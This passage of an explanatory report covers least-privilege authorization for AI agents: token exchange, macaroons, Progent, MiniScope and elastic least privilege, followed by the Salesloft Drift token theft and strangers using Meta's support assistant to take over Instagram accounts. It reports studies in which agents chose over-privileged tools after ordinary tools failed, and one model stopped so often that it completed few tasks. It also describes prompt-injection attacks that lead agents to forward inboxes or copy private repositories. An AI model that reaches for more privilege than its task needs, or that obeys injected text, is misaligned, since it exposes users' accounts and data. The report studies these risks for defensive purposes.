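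Later studies give lower figures because they use different samples and definitions, so the percentages do not form a trend. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 71.2% of the workflows it examined declared no permissions. In *Granite*, Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu (2025) examined the 12,915 jobs that make up 500 workflows from GitHub's most popular repositories, and judged 46.3% of the jobs over-privileged. They object that all the steps in a job share its permissions, so a step that only reads can hold write access meant for another step.

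Giving workflows more write access than they need has caused harm. Moazen and colleagues describe a 2026 attack in which compromised software packages took the tokens of the jobs that ran them and used the tokens' write permission to publish stolen secrets in the victims' own repositories.

The measurement of AI models comes from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), for which they wrote 544 simulated scenarios. Each has a task and six tools, three ordinary and three with greater privilege. In one scenario, the agent must change an employee's manager. An ordinary tool does this through the personnel system, with its usual checks, while a more powerful one writes directly to the employee database. Two AI models and then human reviewers checked that every tool could do the job alone, so an agent never needed a more powerful tool.

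The ordinary tools fail at first, with temporary errors such as a lost connection. The agent has five turns in which to retry, switch tools or stop. Yang and colleagues count a choice a as over-privileged if

∃ t ∈ U such that p(t) < p(a)

where U is the set of sufficient tools that the agent has not yet ruled out and p is a tool's privilege. In practice they treat an ordinary tool as ruled out once the agent has tried it.

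Six of the eleven models chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of scenarios, and three did so in less than 10%. The main trigger was the failure of an ordinary tool. GPT-5.2 chose an over-privileged tool as its first move in only 5 scenarios, but did so in 13 after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably lower the rate of over-privileged choices, and in one model it raised the rate from 50.4% to 60.7%.

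*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight models on the same scenarios. It also counted every use of a powerful tool, including uses after all three ordinary tools had failed once. Those later uses were avoidable too, because an ordinary tool always worked on the second attempt.

| Model | Original study | Repeat, same measure | Repeat, any use of a powerful tool |
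|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% |

The five large models ranked in the same order, but DeepSeek fell below 30% and the result for Llama did not replicate at all. The original measure also makes some models look much more careful than they were. Kimi usually tried every ordinary tool once and then chose a powerful one anyway. Claude usually stopped and reported the failure, so it completed only 19.9% of the tasks.

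Without the artificial errors, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in just 8.1% of scenarios. The headline rates come from a simulation in which something always goes wrong, so they do not measure how often agents use such tools in ordinary work, although real services do sometimes fail. Most of these models also have newer successors.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues then labeled each tool with its privilege. For most models with room to improve, the label alone mainly delayed the use of powerful tools. It worked better with an instruction to prefer the least privilege and retry. With both, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of the scenarios without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%, but it still used a powerful tool in 39.3% of them.

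## Credentials issued for one task

An agent that gets a new credential for each task would not carry permissions from one task to the next. Each credential would allow only what its task needs and last for minutes or hours. Nobody would make dozens of these by hand, so software has to do it. Engineers have good methods for making a narrow credential that services will accept, but deciding what it should allow is harder.

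### Exchanging one token for another

Dana's assistant reaches her calendar through a tool server, which must not simply forward the token that the assistant sends. OAuth token exchange lets the server trade that token for a different one. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, describe the trade:

1. The tool server sends the authorization server the token it received, which identifies Dana. It also proves its own identity, for example with a secret.
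2. It names the service where it will use the new token and the scopes it needs there. It can add another token that identifies the agent.
3. The authorization server checks the tokens and decides, by its own policy, whether this tool server may act for Dana at that service.
4. If so, it returns a new token with a stated lifetime. The token in the standard's example works for one minute.
5. The tool server uses the new token for its request to the calendar service.

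The proof of identity is important. Without it, anyone who stole Dana's token could trade it for tokens to other services.

A careless request can also produce a broader token than the task needs. If the tool server requests a token for several scopes at several services, it is requesting every scope at every service. Suppose Dana's calendar and mail services both use the scopes "read" and "write", and the task is to read the calendar and send a message. A single token for both scopes at both services would also allow the assistant to read her mail and change her calendar. Two separate tokens would avoid this. The standard allows an authorization server to issue a narrower token than the one it received, but does not require it to.

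The new token may name only Dana, which amounts to impersonation, or both her and the assistant. *AI Identity* (2026) describes tokens that list the user and the agent in separate fields, so the service can identify who is acting for whom. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds that existing standards have no consistent way to record this. The problem grows when one agent hands work to another, because no widely deployed token format lets a service verify the whole chain of delegation, according to *AI Identity*.

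### Permission for one payment

An ordinary scope is a short label with no room for an amount or a recipient. Rich authorization requests, an OAuth extension published in 2023 as RFC 9396, add a structured description of what the application may do. Each entry in the description has a type, which determines its other fields. One of the specification's examples is a payment of €123.50 to "Merchant A". The application sends this description to the bank's authorization server, which can show the user the amount and the recipient. If the user agrees, the server issues a token tied to those details, and the payment service checks the payment request against them.

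Dana could use the same method to approve one message to Lee this Friday, if her mail service supported a type with fields for the recipient and the number of messages. An application cannot add a limit that the service does not support.

*Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that finer scopes will never be enough, because some of the values they would have to specify come from the task. If Dana tells her assistant to pay the plumber's invoice, the amount is in her email, so the bank cannot check the payment against it. She can approve a maximum in advance, which leaves room for error, or approve the exact amount once the agent has read it, which requires another prompt.

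### Telling the service about the agent

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a token that identifies the user, another that identifies and describes the agent, and a delegation token that links the two and lists what the agent may do. A service that checks all three can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that a particular person authorized it, and that the authorization covers the requested action.

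One of their examples shows why a service might need a description of the agent. A physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as if it had all of a physician's abilities and gives it a patient's full record, including a video assessment. The agent can only process text, so it produces a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which everyone overlooks. If the agent's token had listed this limitation, the portal could have sent the video to a person for review.

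South and colleagues also suggest separate credentials for a person's work assistant and private assistant, which would keep the private assistant out of work files. An assistant that held both credentials could still copy text from one setting to the other, as the GitHub agent did between repositories. The approach depends on services that check the extra information and act on it, and on truthful descriptions of agents.

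### Tokens that can only shrink

Agents increasingly pass parts of a task to other agents. South warns that these chains of delegation lack a clear way to narrow authority at each step. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, would require each handover to reduce the scope and each receiving system to check the entire chain. Ibrahim and Li point out that doing this with ordinary OAuth takes several nested tokens.

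Macaroons, which researchers at Google introduced in 2014, make narrowing much easier. A macaroon is a token to which any holder can add restrictions, and which no holder can widen. It relies on HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the key. Dana's mail service has a secret key K and issues a macaroon with an identifier, id, and a signature:

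σ₀ = HMAC(K, id)

Whoever holds the macaroon can add a restriction c₁, such as "only to Lee". The old signature serves as the key for the new one, and the holder then discards it:

σ₁ = HMAC(σ₀, c₁)

Dana's assistant could add "before 5 p.m. on Friday" in the same way and give the resulting credential to a second agent. When that agent sends a message, the mail service starts from K, recomputes the signatures in order and checks each restriction. If the agent has deleted "only to Lee", the final signature won't match, and the agent can't forge one that does without σ₀, which it never received.

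The holder of a macaroon can add a restriction to it without contacting the mail service, whereas a token exchange requires a request to the authorization server each time. But an agent that has seen the original macaroon can use it to avoid the added restriction, and a service must reject any macaroon containing a restriction it doesn't understand.

Narrowing also has to start from a sensible scope. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that matches scopes to the meaning of a task and then issues macaroons. The cryptography prevents later agents from gaining permissions, but it cannot correct a poor initial scope. An agent can also pass on everything it holds.

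### Keeping the secret from the agent

An agent could leak even a narrow token. With a credential broker, the agent has only a session token that does not work at the service itself. The broker checks each request, then swaps in the real credential. Zhou and Zhang also describe a stricter design, SUDP, in which the user approves a description of one operation and a custodian carries out only that operation.

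A broker can also impose limits that a service doesn't offer. Railway had no token that could only manage domains, but a broker could have held PocketOS's token and forwarded only requests about domains. This would have protected the database as long as no copy of the token remained in a file that the agent could read. But a broker is an attractive target, because it holds working credentials for everyone it serves.

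### Progent: rules on each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies its limits to tool calls. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids a tool and can set conditions on its arguments, such as the recipient of a message. Software checks every call against these rules, starting with those that forbid. If no rule covers a call, Progent blocks it and returns a reason, so that the agent can try something else.

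A language model writes the policy from the user's request and revises it as the agent learns more. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, the user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. The initial policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack. The model proposes adding the tools for this, and the wider policy requires approval.
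3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model limits posting to that name, and this narrower policy takes effect automatically.
4. A recent message contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If it fools the model into proposing a rule that allows this, the wider policy again requires approval. If nobody approves it, Progent blocks the forwarding, and the agent can still post the summary.

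Progent does not rely on the model to recognise which changes widen the policy. It uses a solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can hold. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Between approvals, therefore, the set of permitted calls can only shrink, whatever the model writes.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the material the agents read. GPT-4o was the agent and also wrote the policies.

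| Setting on AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Initial policy only, no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every widening approved | 1.0% |
| Updates, with every widening refused | Slightly less than 1.0% |
| A careful person reviews the initial policy and every widening | 0% |

On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still worked there used tools with names and descriptions closely resembling those of legitimate tools. Task completion stayed close to that of the unprotected agent on both benchmarks.

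The headline figure of 1.0% comes from the setting that approved every widening, so the solver's guarantee contributed nothing to it. The figure shows that a language model can write good policies from a clear request. The 0% result depends on a reviewer who refuses any rule that adds a malicious address, so it doesn't show how ordinary users would do. Some models also resist injection better on their own. Against Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8% of the attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it.

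Shi and colleagues report that only 6% of Progent's policy updates widened the policy and so required approval. Progent also adds overhead by running a language model after each tool call to decide whether the policy needs an update, and again to write the update.

Progent assumes that the user's request is honest, and it can only stop calls that pass through it. Its easiest installation, as a proxy between the agent and its tools, does not cover tools built into the agent. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees require correct and complete policies, and that malicious tool results could cause a policy update to relax them. The solver detects such a relaxation but cannot distinguish a malicious one from the one the to-do list required. Both come from an email, so the approver has to decide whether the change is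 legitimate.

### MiniScope: permissions derived from a plan

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, do not use a language model to choose permissions. The agent submits its plan as a list of calls. MiniScope, which knows from each service's documentation which scopes permit which calls, selects the scopes that cover the plan at the lowest cost:

minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v), where x(v) is 1 if scope v is selected and 0 otherwise

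subject to the condition that at least one selected scope permits each planned call. The cost of a scope is the number of different calls it permits. MiniScope has to solve this as an optimisation problem because several scopes may permit the same call, as they do for 24 of Google Calendar's 37 calls.

MiniScope then asks the user for any scope that the agent doesn't yet have. The user can refuse, or allow the scope once, for the session or always. MiniScope also acts as a broker, forwarding only permitted calls. If injected text in an email causes the agent to add a deletion to its plan, the plan needs a broader scope, so MiniScope asks the user for it.

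Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope with model-written requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, and compared it with language models asked to choose the scopes. GPT-5's choices permitted on average 3% to 12% more calls than MiniScope's, depending on the type of task, and Qwen 3's permitted up to 119% more. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the running time, excluding the time users took to answer. On tasks involving several applications, having GPT-5 choose the scopes roughly quadrupled the running time. The evaluation did not measure attack success or task completion, so it cannot show whether MiniScope or Progent protects users better.

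MiniScope also found excess permissions in products that people already use. Zhu and colleagues compared the permissions requested by ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors with the minimum their tools needed, and found that six connectors requested more than that. ChatGPT's Gmail connector was advertised as only reading mail, but it requested scopes that permitted 50 calls, including some that change or delete mail. Scopes permitting 32 calls would have been enough.

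The method has a weakness that would affect Dana. Google offers one scope for reading events on calendars the user owns and another for reading events on any calendar she can open. According to Zhu and colleagues, the first permits more kinds of call. MiniScope prefers the scope that permits fewer, so for a call that either scope permits, it would choose the second, which includes her family's calendars. That scope permits fewer kinds of call but covers more calendars, so counting calls cannot determine which scope is the lesser privilege for Dana. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope's designers do not discuss whether its answer is unique.

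MiniScope also depends on services behaving as documented and on users judging requests well. It does not check arguments, so it could not restrict Dana's assistant to writing only to Lee, whereas a Progent rule could.

### Elastic least privilege: paying for permissions by the minute

Progent and MiniScope decide whether an agent may act, but neither shows it how much privilege each of its options would require. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose charging the agent for the permissions it holds and showing it the prices. Their design, elastic least privilege, has five main parts:

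- The baseline is the small set of permissions that the agent always holds at no cost.
- The envelope is the most it can hold unless its owner changes the policy.
- The ceiling forbids certain operations and combinations at any price. One forbidden combination is all three properties in the Agents Rule of Two.
- A lease is a temporary permission above the baseline, which the agent can give back early.
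- The budget pays for leases and refills at a steady rate. When it reaches zero, the component that issues credentials withdraws every lease.

The cost per minute is

ρ = s · Σ h · w

The sum runs over all current leases. The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or other people's access. The multiplier h starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. The multiplier s rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination:

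s = 1 / (1 − φ)

where φ is the share of the combination already present. With one of the three Rule of Two properties, s is 1.5. With two it is 3, and the ceiling refuses the third.

For example, an agent might need to fix a failing build in a public repository. Its baseline lets it read the repository's issues, which strangers can write, so it already has one property, untrusted input. Write access adds another, the power to change things. The costs before any increase for repeated requests are as follows.

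| Leases held | Sum of weights | s | Cost per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the code | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Read and write the code | 1 + 3 = 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Read, write and administer | 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 | 3 | 39 |

The last row only illustrates the formula, since the ceiling in Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa's example forbids administrative changes.

Suppose the agent spends six minutes reading the code to find the fault, which uses 6 × 1.5 = 9 units. It then makes its second request, for write access, six minutes after the first. The effect of a request halves every 30 minutes, so the new lease has h = 1 + 0.25 × 2^(−6/30) ≈ 1.22. The rate rises to 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3) ≈ 14 units a minute, so six minutes of writing uses about 84 units, for a total of 93. An agent that took both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would use 20 × 12 = 240 units and hold write access for 20 minutes instead of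 six.

The same example includes an injection attack like the one on GitHub. The agent leases read access to eight private repositories, one a minute, and the rate charged to its budget rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. The remaining budget is too small for a ninth lease, and about ten minutes later it runs out and the agent loses access to all eight. The ceiling blocks the agent's attempts to publish, even after the leases have ended. The session keeps the "sensitive data" property until the agent's context is gone, because the context may still contain private code.

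The ceiling is the important limit here because an injected agent could copy each repository within seconds and end the lease immediately, using almost none of its budget. By the proposal's formula, it could probably read all 48 private repositories in the example on one full budget. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa acknowledge that the budget limits how long an agent holds permissions, not how much harm it does. They would put irreversible actions under the ceiling or require approval for each use.

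The ceiling deals with dangerous combinations, which Surapani and colleagues call one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorization. It works only if every tool has accurate labels and every route to a service passes through the issuer. A token in a forgotten file, like the one at PocketOS, would bypass the system.

Elastic least privilege has been proposed but not evaluated. Its numbers come from a short simulation with settings chosen to illustrate the model, and nobody has shown that agents would respond to the prices. The closest evidence is the October test by Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, in which privilege labels reduced premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. Labels in the same format that gave a tool's typical response time had no such effect, so the models were responding to the information about privilege. But the privilege labels were fixed,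 and the models had no budget to spend.

### Approval fatigue

Each of these designs sends its difficult cases to a person. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, but people who almost always click "yes" are likely to miss the occasional request that matters.

People might be more attentive to prompts if they saw fewer of them. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use and found that MiniScope required confirmation for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the user's habits. A simulated security-conscious user saw a quarter as many prompts as with a system that prompted separately for each kind of call. MiniScope reduces prompts by granting broader permissions, since approving one scope permits every call within it. Elastic least privilege would instead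 combine requests. In the attack on private repositories, the owner would get one prompt for access to 22 repositories, which would look much stranger during an issue summary than a prompt for access to one.

MiniScope shows users the service's own description of a scope, which in Dana's case did not mention recipients. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa would instead build the explanation from facts the issuer holds, such as the task and the requested permissions, because an injected instruction could control the agent's account of why it needs access.

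### Revocation

Token exchange makes it harder for an owner who discovers a mistake to withdraw permissions that an agent already has. Jones and colleagues explain that the new token has no lasting link to the old one, so revoking the original does not generally revoke tokens obtained from it. If Dana disconnects her assistant, a token that its tool server obtained a moment earlier may continue to work until it expires. This could matter if the token lasts all day, but it hardly matters with the standard's one-minute token.

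Short-lived credentials make up for weak revocation but must be renewed more often. South notes that long tasks can outlast their tokens and need a safe way to obtain new ones. A refresh token solves that problem but is itself a long-lived credential. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa report that GitHub already lets an application obtain tokens that last an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. They would need faster revocation for their own, shorter leases.

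Revocation is also complicated when several people share an agent. If Dana withdraws her permission, the agent may still have Lee's. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a design that records who authorized whom as a network. Revoking one link ends an agent's access only if no independent chain of permission remains.

A permission can end after an agent has started an action but before the action is complete. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent whose trading limit falls while its order waits in a queue. A worker that treats the queued order as approved will submit it anyway. Shajari proposes giving each approval a version number and having the system check that the number is still current just before it places the order.

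### The Salesloft Drift thefts

A large theft in August 2025 shows the benefits and limits of expiry and narrower scopes. Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected Drift to those companies' accounts at Salesforce, a service for customer records. Thieves obtained the tokens from Drift's cloud systems, without any malfunction by the agent itself. According to Google's security researchers, the thieves used the tokens between 8 and 18 August to export data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies, then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August.

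Short-lived access tokens alone would probably have changed little. Drift needed to reach Salesforce at any hour, so it also had refresh tokens, and a thief who breaks into the system that stores them may be able to keep renewing access. A separate token for each conversation would have helped only if something outside Drift's systems, such as a broker run by each customer, had issued it. The thieves would then have found tokens only for the conversations in progress.

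Narrower scopes would have made more difference. A sales chatbot needs to look up contacts and record new ones, but it seldom needs to export a company's support cases. Those cases were especially valuable to the thieves because customers paste keys and error logs into them. Cloudflare found 104 of its API tokens in the data taken from its account. If the Drift token had not given access to support cases, the thieves could not have used it to take those keys, though they could still have taken names and email addresses.

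The identity company Okta accepted connections to its Salesforce account only from approved network addresses, so the stolen token did not work from the thieves' computers. Such a rule limits where someone can use a token, which its scope and expiry date do not.

Revoking the tokens ended the access but could not recover the exported records. Each victim also had to find and replace any passwords and keys in the exported records, because Salesloft could not revoke those. Drift was in effect a broker for hundreds of companies. The companies' own staff and agents could not reach the tokens it held, but one intrusion exposed them all.

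### Whether a permitted action is a good one

Suppose all these mechanisms work as intended when Dana's assistant asks to pay the plumber. Dana approves a payment of €123.50 to the right account, a broker holds the credential, and the token expires a minute later. The invoice could still be a duplicate of one she paid last week. The bank can check the payee, amount and time, but the token doesn't show whether Dana owes the money.

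Shajari contrasts agents with employees, who may hold back from something they are permitted to do because it would be inappropriate or needs a colleague's opinion. Organisations can give staff broad access partly because they expect this judgment, and because staff who abuse their access risk their jobs and reputations. An agent has no career to lose, and its owner cannot assume that it will recognise an exceptional case. Shajari's system would reduce an agent's authority when conditions change, for instance by requiring human approval for trades in a disrupted market. But Shajari concedes that writing a requirement into a policy provides no protection if nobody can reliably observe or enforce it.

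## Meta's support assistant: account changes for the wrong person

In spring 2026, strangers took over thousands of Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to add a new email address to an account and then resetting the password. Meta, which owns Instagram, had built the assistant to help people recover their accounts, so these were ordinary requests, but no software stopped them when they came from someone other than the account's owner.

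### The takeovers

Meta announced tests of the assistant on Facebook in December 2025 and released it on Facebook and Instagram on 19 March 2026. Meta (2026) promised that the assistant would make changes such as password resets as well as give advice, and would typically respond in under five seconds. The assistant had also begun to help people who could not log in, starting with some cases in the United States and Canada.

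The takeovers began around 17 April, according to a Maine filing described in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (this week in security). Telegram users may have been discussing the flaw since March. Meta says it discovered the problem on 31 May, when instructions were spreading on Telegram. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the next day that the issue was resolved, but The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reported further takeovers a day later.

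Meta told Maine's attorney general that the attack had potentially affected 20,225 people. The figure counts users without two-factor authentication (a second proof at login, such as a code from the user's phone) whose passwords were reset through the tool and whose accounts a stranger had probably entered. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* explains that the true number may be lower because some of these users may have reset their own passwords. That total averages about 460 accounts a day for more than six weeks.

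*In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026), a New York Times article, gives a larger figure of about 34,000 affected accounts, based on internal Meta documents. Attackers got into 20,000 of them. For some of the other 14,000, two-factor authentication may have blocked the login after an attacker reset the password. The attackers also took over the user names of more than 3,500 accounts. Short names sell well, and the hackers claimed to have taken names worth over half a million dollars in total, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

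The internal documents list the home-security company SimpliSafe and a senior US Space Force official among the victims. News reports also connect the flaw to the Obama White House account, which had not posted since 2017 until pro-Iranian messages appeared on it. That connection is less certain. Meta confirmed that the account was hacked but did not say how, and Android Central's *Meta AI was used to steal many high-profile Instagram accounts*, citing the BBC, reports that Stone disputed claims about world leaders' accounts.

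### The check that did not run

Meta intended the recovery tool to send a password reset link only to an email address already on the account. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, attributes the failure to a bug in a separate piece of code. The bug kept the system from properly comparing the address the user supplied with the one on file, so it sent the link to the new address instead of refusing.

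The hackers' own videos suggest a slightly different sequence. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* describes one in which the user asks the assistant to link a new address to the account. Meta does not mention any change to the address on file in its letter. In both versions, a stranger was given a way to set a new password.

The tool apparently also considered the user's location, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026). Location is poor proof of account ownership because users can disguise it and many other people live in the same city as the owner.

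Two-factor authentication probably protected accounts from the takeovers. Engadget reported that the takeovers succeeded even against accounts that used it, but Meta's letter contradicts this, and the hackers told their Telegram followers that the method failed on such accounts. Meta and the hackers had little reason to agree unless it was true. The login system required the second proof regardless of what the assistant had done.

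Stone said that back-end checks had failed and that the problem "wasn't due to the AI agent itself". That describes the bug fairly, but Meta had also chosen to let a chatbot start password resets for people it had not identified. Willison (2026) criticises that choice and says the attack hardly qualifies as prompt injection. Nobody had to trick the model, since the request in the video was short and plain. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* (2026) argues that a more capable model would have handed over the same accounts. A more cautious model might have refused, but it could not have told an owner with a new address from a stranger using the conversation alone.

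Meta disabled the tool on 31 May, cancelled the outstanding reset links and locked the potentially affected accounts until their users verified their identities. It promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems. According to the internal documents, Meta otherwise paused only one experiment, a chat for forgotten Instagram passwords, and left its other products running.

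### Why a narrower credential would not have helped

Meta's assistant needed the permissions it used, unlike the agents at PocketOS and on GitHub, which held permissions that their tasks did not require. Meta's product page says the assistant's jobs include changing contact information and helping users regain access to their accounts.

Even a credential issued for a single task would have allowed the attack. Suppose Meta's software gave the assistant permission to change one email address on one account, once, within the next minute. A stranger who names somebody else's account needs only that permission. If the software set the credential's scope from the request, the stranger's request would produce a credential that authorizes the theft.

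Meta could have stopped the attack its letter describes by giving the assistant a tool that accepts only an account name and sends the link to the address on file, leaving the model no way to enter another. This is a good default, but it doesn't help someone who has lost both the password and access to the old mailbox. Helping that person requires letting the assistant use a new address, and that permission has to depend on who is asking.

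### Requester, deputy, authority and victim

The assistant was a confused deputy, using its own authority for someone who had none. The table sets it beside the two earlier cases.

| | Tymshare, about 1977 | GitHub demonstration, 2025 | Instagram, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requester | A user who names the billing file | A stranger who files an issue | A stranger who asks for help with an account |
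| Deputy | The compiler | The coding assistant | The support assistant |
| Authority | Permission to write in a system directory | The repository owner's token | Meta's power over its users' accounts |
| Victim | The company | The repository owner | The account's owner |

In the GitHub case, the victim started the session and gave the agent her own token, so she could have given it one with narrower permissions. The Instagram account owners took no part in the conversation and gave the assistant no credentials. It acted with Meta's authority, which extended to people who had never used the assistant. The owners' main protection was to turn on two-factor authentication.

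Stack Overflow explains that the requester's identity gets lost because a sentence typed into a chat carries no proof of who wrote it, unlike a program's direct call to a service. The model turns the sentence into a tool call, and unless other software attaches the user's identity to that call, the service can identify only the assistant as the caller.

Attackers also talk human support staff into giving them access, as Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, points out. Stack Overflow is therefore too generous to people when it argues that a human support worker would have stopped the attack because companies used to leave such checks to their staff's judgment. An employee might well have balked at a new address for the Obama White House, but for an unknown user with a plausible story, the employee would have had little more to go on than the model did.

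### Proof checked outside the model

The most direct remedy is for ordinary software to verify that the user owns the account before the assistant can change anything. Stack Overflow gives a code example. In the faulty version, the function that adds a recovery address takes an account and an address, and adds the address without checking who is asking. The corrected function also takes the logged-in user's identity and stops with an error unless that user owns the account. The identity comes from the login system, so nothing the user writes in the chat can change it.

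Meta had planned an address check outside the model, but it failed on one route to a password reset and let strangers in for six weeks. Railway had a similar gap, because its undo covered one way of deleting a volume but not another. Putting Meta's check inside the function that sends the reset link would cover every route that uses that function. The check should also block the request whenever it cannot confirm a match. A bug would then be noticed sooner, because it would lock out honest users, who would complain within days.

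Requiring proof disadvantages owners who don't have it. Meta accepts several kinds, including a familiar device and an optional selfie video, but a selfie is of little use for a shop's account or one that has never shown its owner's face. Collecting these videos also means holding more sensitive data about people trying to recover their accounts.

### A credential bound to the customer

Meta could also avoid giving the assistant any standing authority over accounts. When a customer logs in, the session would receive a short-lived credential that works only on that customer's account. A stranger could still ask the assistant to change someone else's account, but the assistant would have no credential for it.

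This protects more than the address check does because it covers every operation, including ones whose designers forgot to add a check. It would also be useful well beyond account recovery. The same week Meta disabled the recovery tool, it launched a Business Agent that takes bookings and payments for companies. If that agent's credential covered only the orders of the customer it was talking to, a stranger could not persuade it to refund or redirect somebody else's order. The credential would still need to narrowly limit what the agent could do with the customer's own orders.

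Binding the credential to the customer is straightforward when the customer is already logged in, and according to Meta's product page, these are the customers for whom the assistant handles every topic. Engineers have to carry the customer's identity through each system the assistant uses, which is tedious but familiar work. Binding cannot help people who are locked out until they prove ownership some other way, because there is no authenticated customer to bind the credential to. It also does not protect someone who leaves a phone unlocked and unattended, so changing a recovery address should require a fresh login even in an open session.

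### A delay with notice to the old address

With a delay, Meta would accept the request but wait, say, three days before using the new address. Meanwhile, it would email the old address, and anyone who could read that email could cancel the change. This would protect the owner even if the identity check was weak or a bug bypassed it, much as Railway's 48-hour wait protects a customer no matter which token the agent finds.

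Alerting an account's owner to a change helps much less if the change isn't delayed. Meta said in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) that it was sending better alerts about risky activity, but an attacker with a reset link needs only minutes. Warnings can still help when the first attempt fails. A Krebs on Security reader described turning on two-factor authentication in response to several emails Instagram had sent the week before, which apologised for trouble logging in. It is unclear whether those emails resulted from this attack.

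A delay is hardest on people whose accounts have already been stolen, because they wait three more days while the thief messages their friends. If the thief has replaced the address on file, the notice goes to the thief, who can cancel the rightful owner's request. Sending the notice to every address the account has used in recent months would avoid that. Freezing the account during the wait would stop the thief's messages, but then anyone could shut down a rival's account by filing a false request. The notice also fails if nobody reads the old mailbox, which is quite possible for an account unused since 2017.

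### Owners who cannot pass the checks

The serious objection to strict identity checks is that they turn away real account owners along with impostors. People ask for recovery because they have lost what would prove who they are, and they may have a new phone and no access to the old email account. Meta admitted in December 2025 that its support had not always met expectations. CityNews' *Facebook owner signs undertaking with Canada privacy czar for easier account recovery* (2026) reports that Meta signed a compliance letter with Canada's privacy commissioner in late November 2026, after 60 complaints from people locked out of their accounts. Meta promised "reasonable efforts" to help them and will ask for less information.

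Meta told Isaac and Tan that, because of its AI agents, the number of people in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts rose by 30% last year. This is weaker evidence for the assistant than it seems. When Meta announced a similar figure in December 2025, it was still only testing the assistant, and it credited better device recognition and simpler verification, which are improvements to the checks. The announced figure was also a relative increase in the success rate, with no starting rate given, so it could describe a rise from 40% to 52%.

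Demanding one fixed proof from everyone would be cruel, but that objection does not justify what happened on Instagram, because lax recovery also locks people out. Whenever a stranger was given an account, its owner had to recover it, and some of those owners told 404 Media that they could not reach a human. Lax checks also attract impostors. Once the instructions were circulating, a request to the recovery tool was more likely to come from a thief than in March, so a standard of proof that suited the earlier mix of requests would have been too low.

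Meta could vary its checks according to the strength of a person's proof and the type of account. An owner on a familiar device who can still read the old mailbox could get a link immediately. Someone with weaker proof could wait a few days while Meta notifies the old addresses. A trained employee could handle requests from people with almost no proof, and any request for an account that is famous or has a valuable name. Stack Overflow likewise includes account recovery among the actions that need human approval or a firm rule. Employee review would be the expensive part of this approach. In its March announcement, Meta said people would keep a key role in its highest-risk decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police, but it did not mention account recovery.

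## Project Vend and Andon Market: agents with email, a card and a phone

Meta's assistant worked inside Meta's own systems, but an agent that runs a shop needs email, money and sometimes a telephone to deal with suppliers, customers and staff. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents by having them run small businesses, has given its agents more access in stages since 2025.

| Deployment | Email | Buying | People within reach |
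|---|---|---|---|
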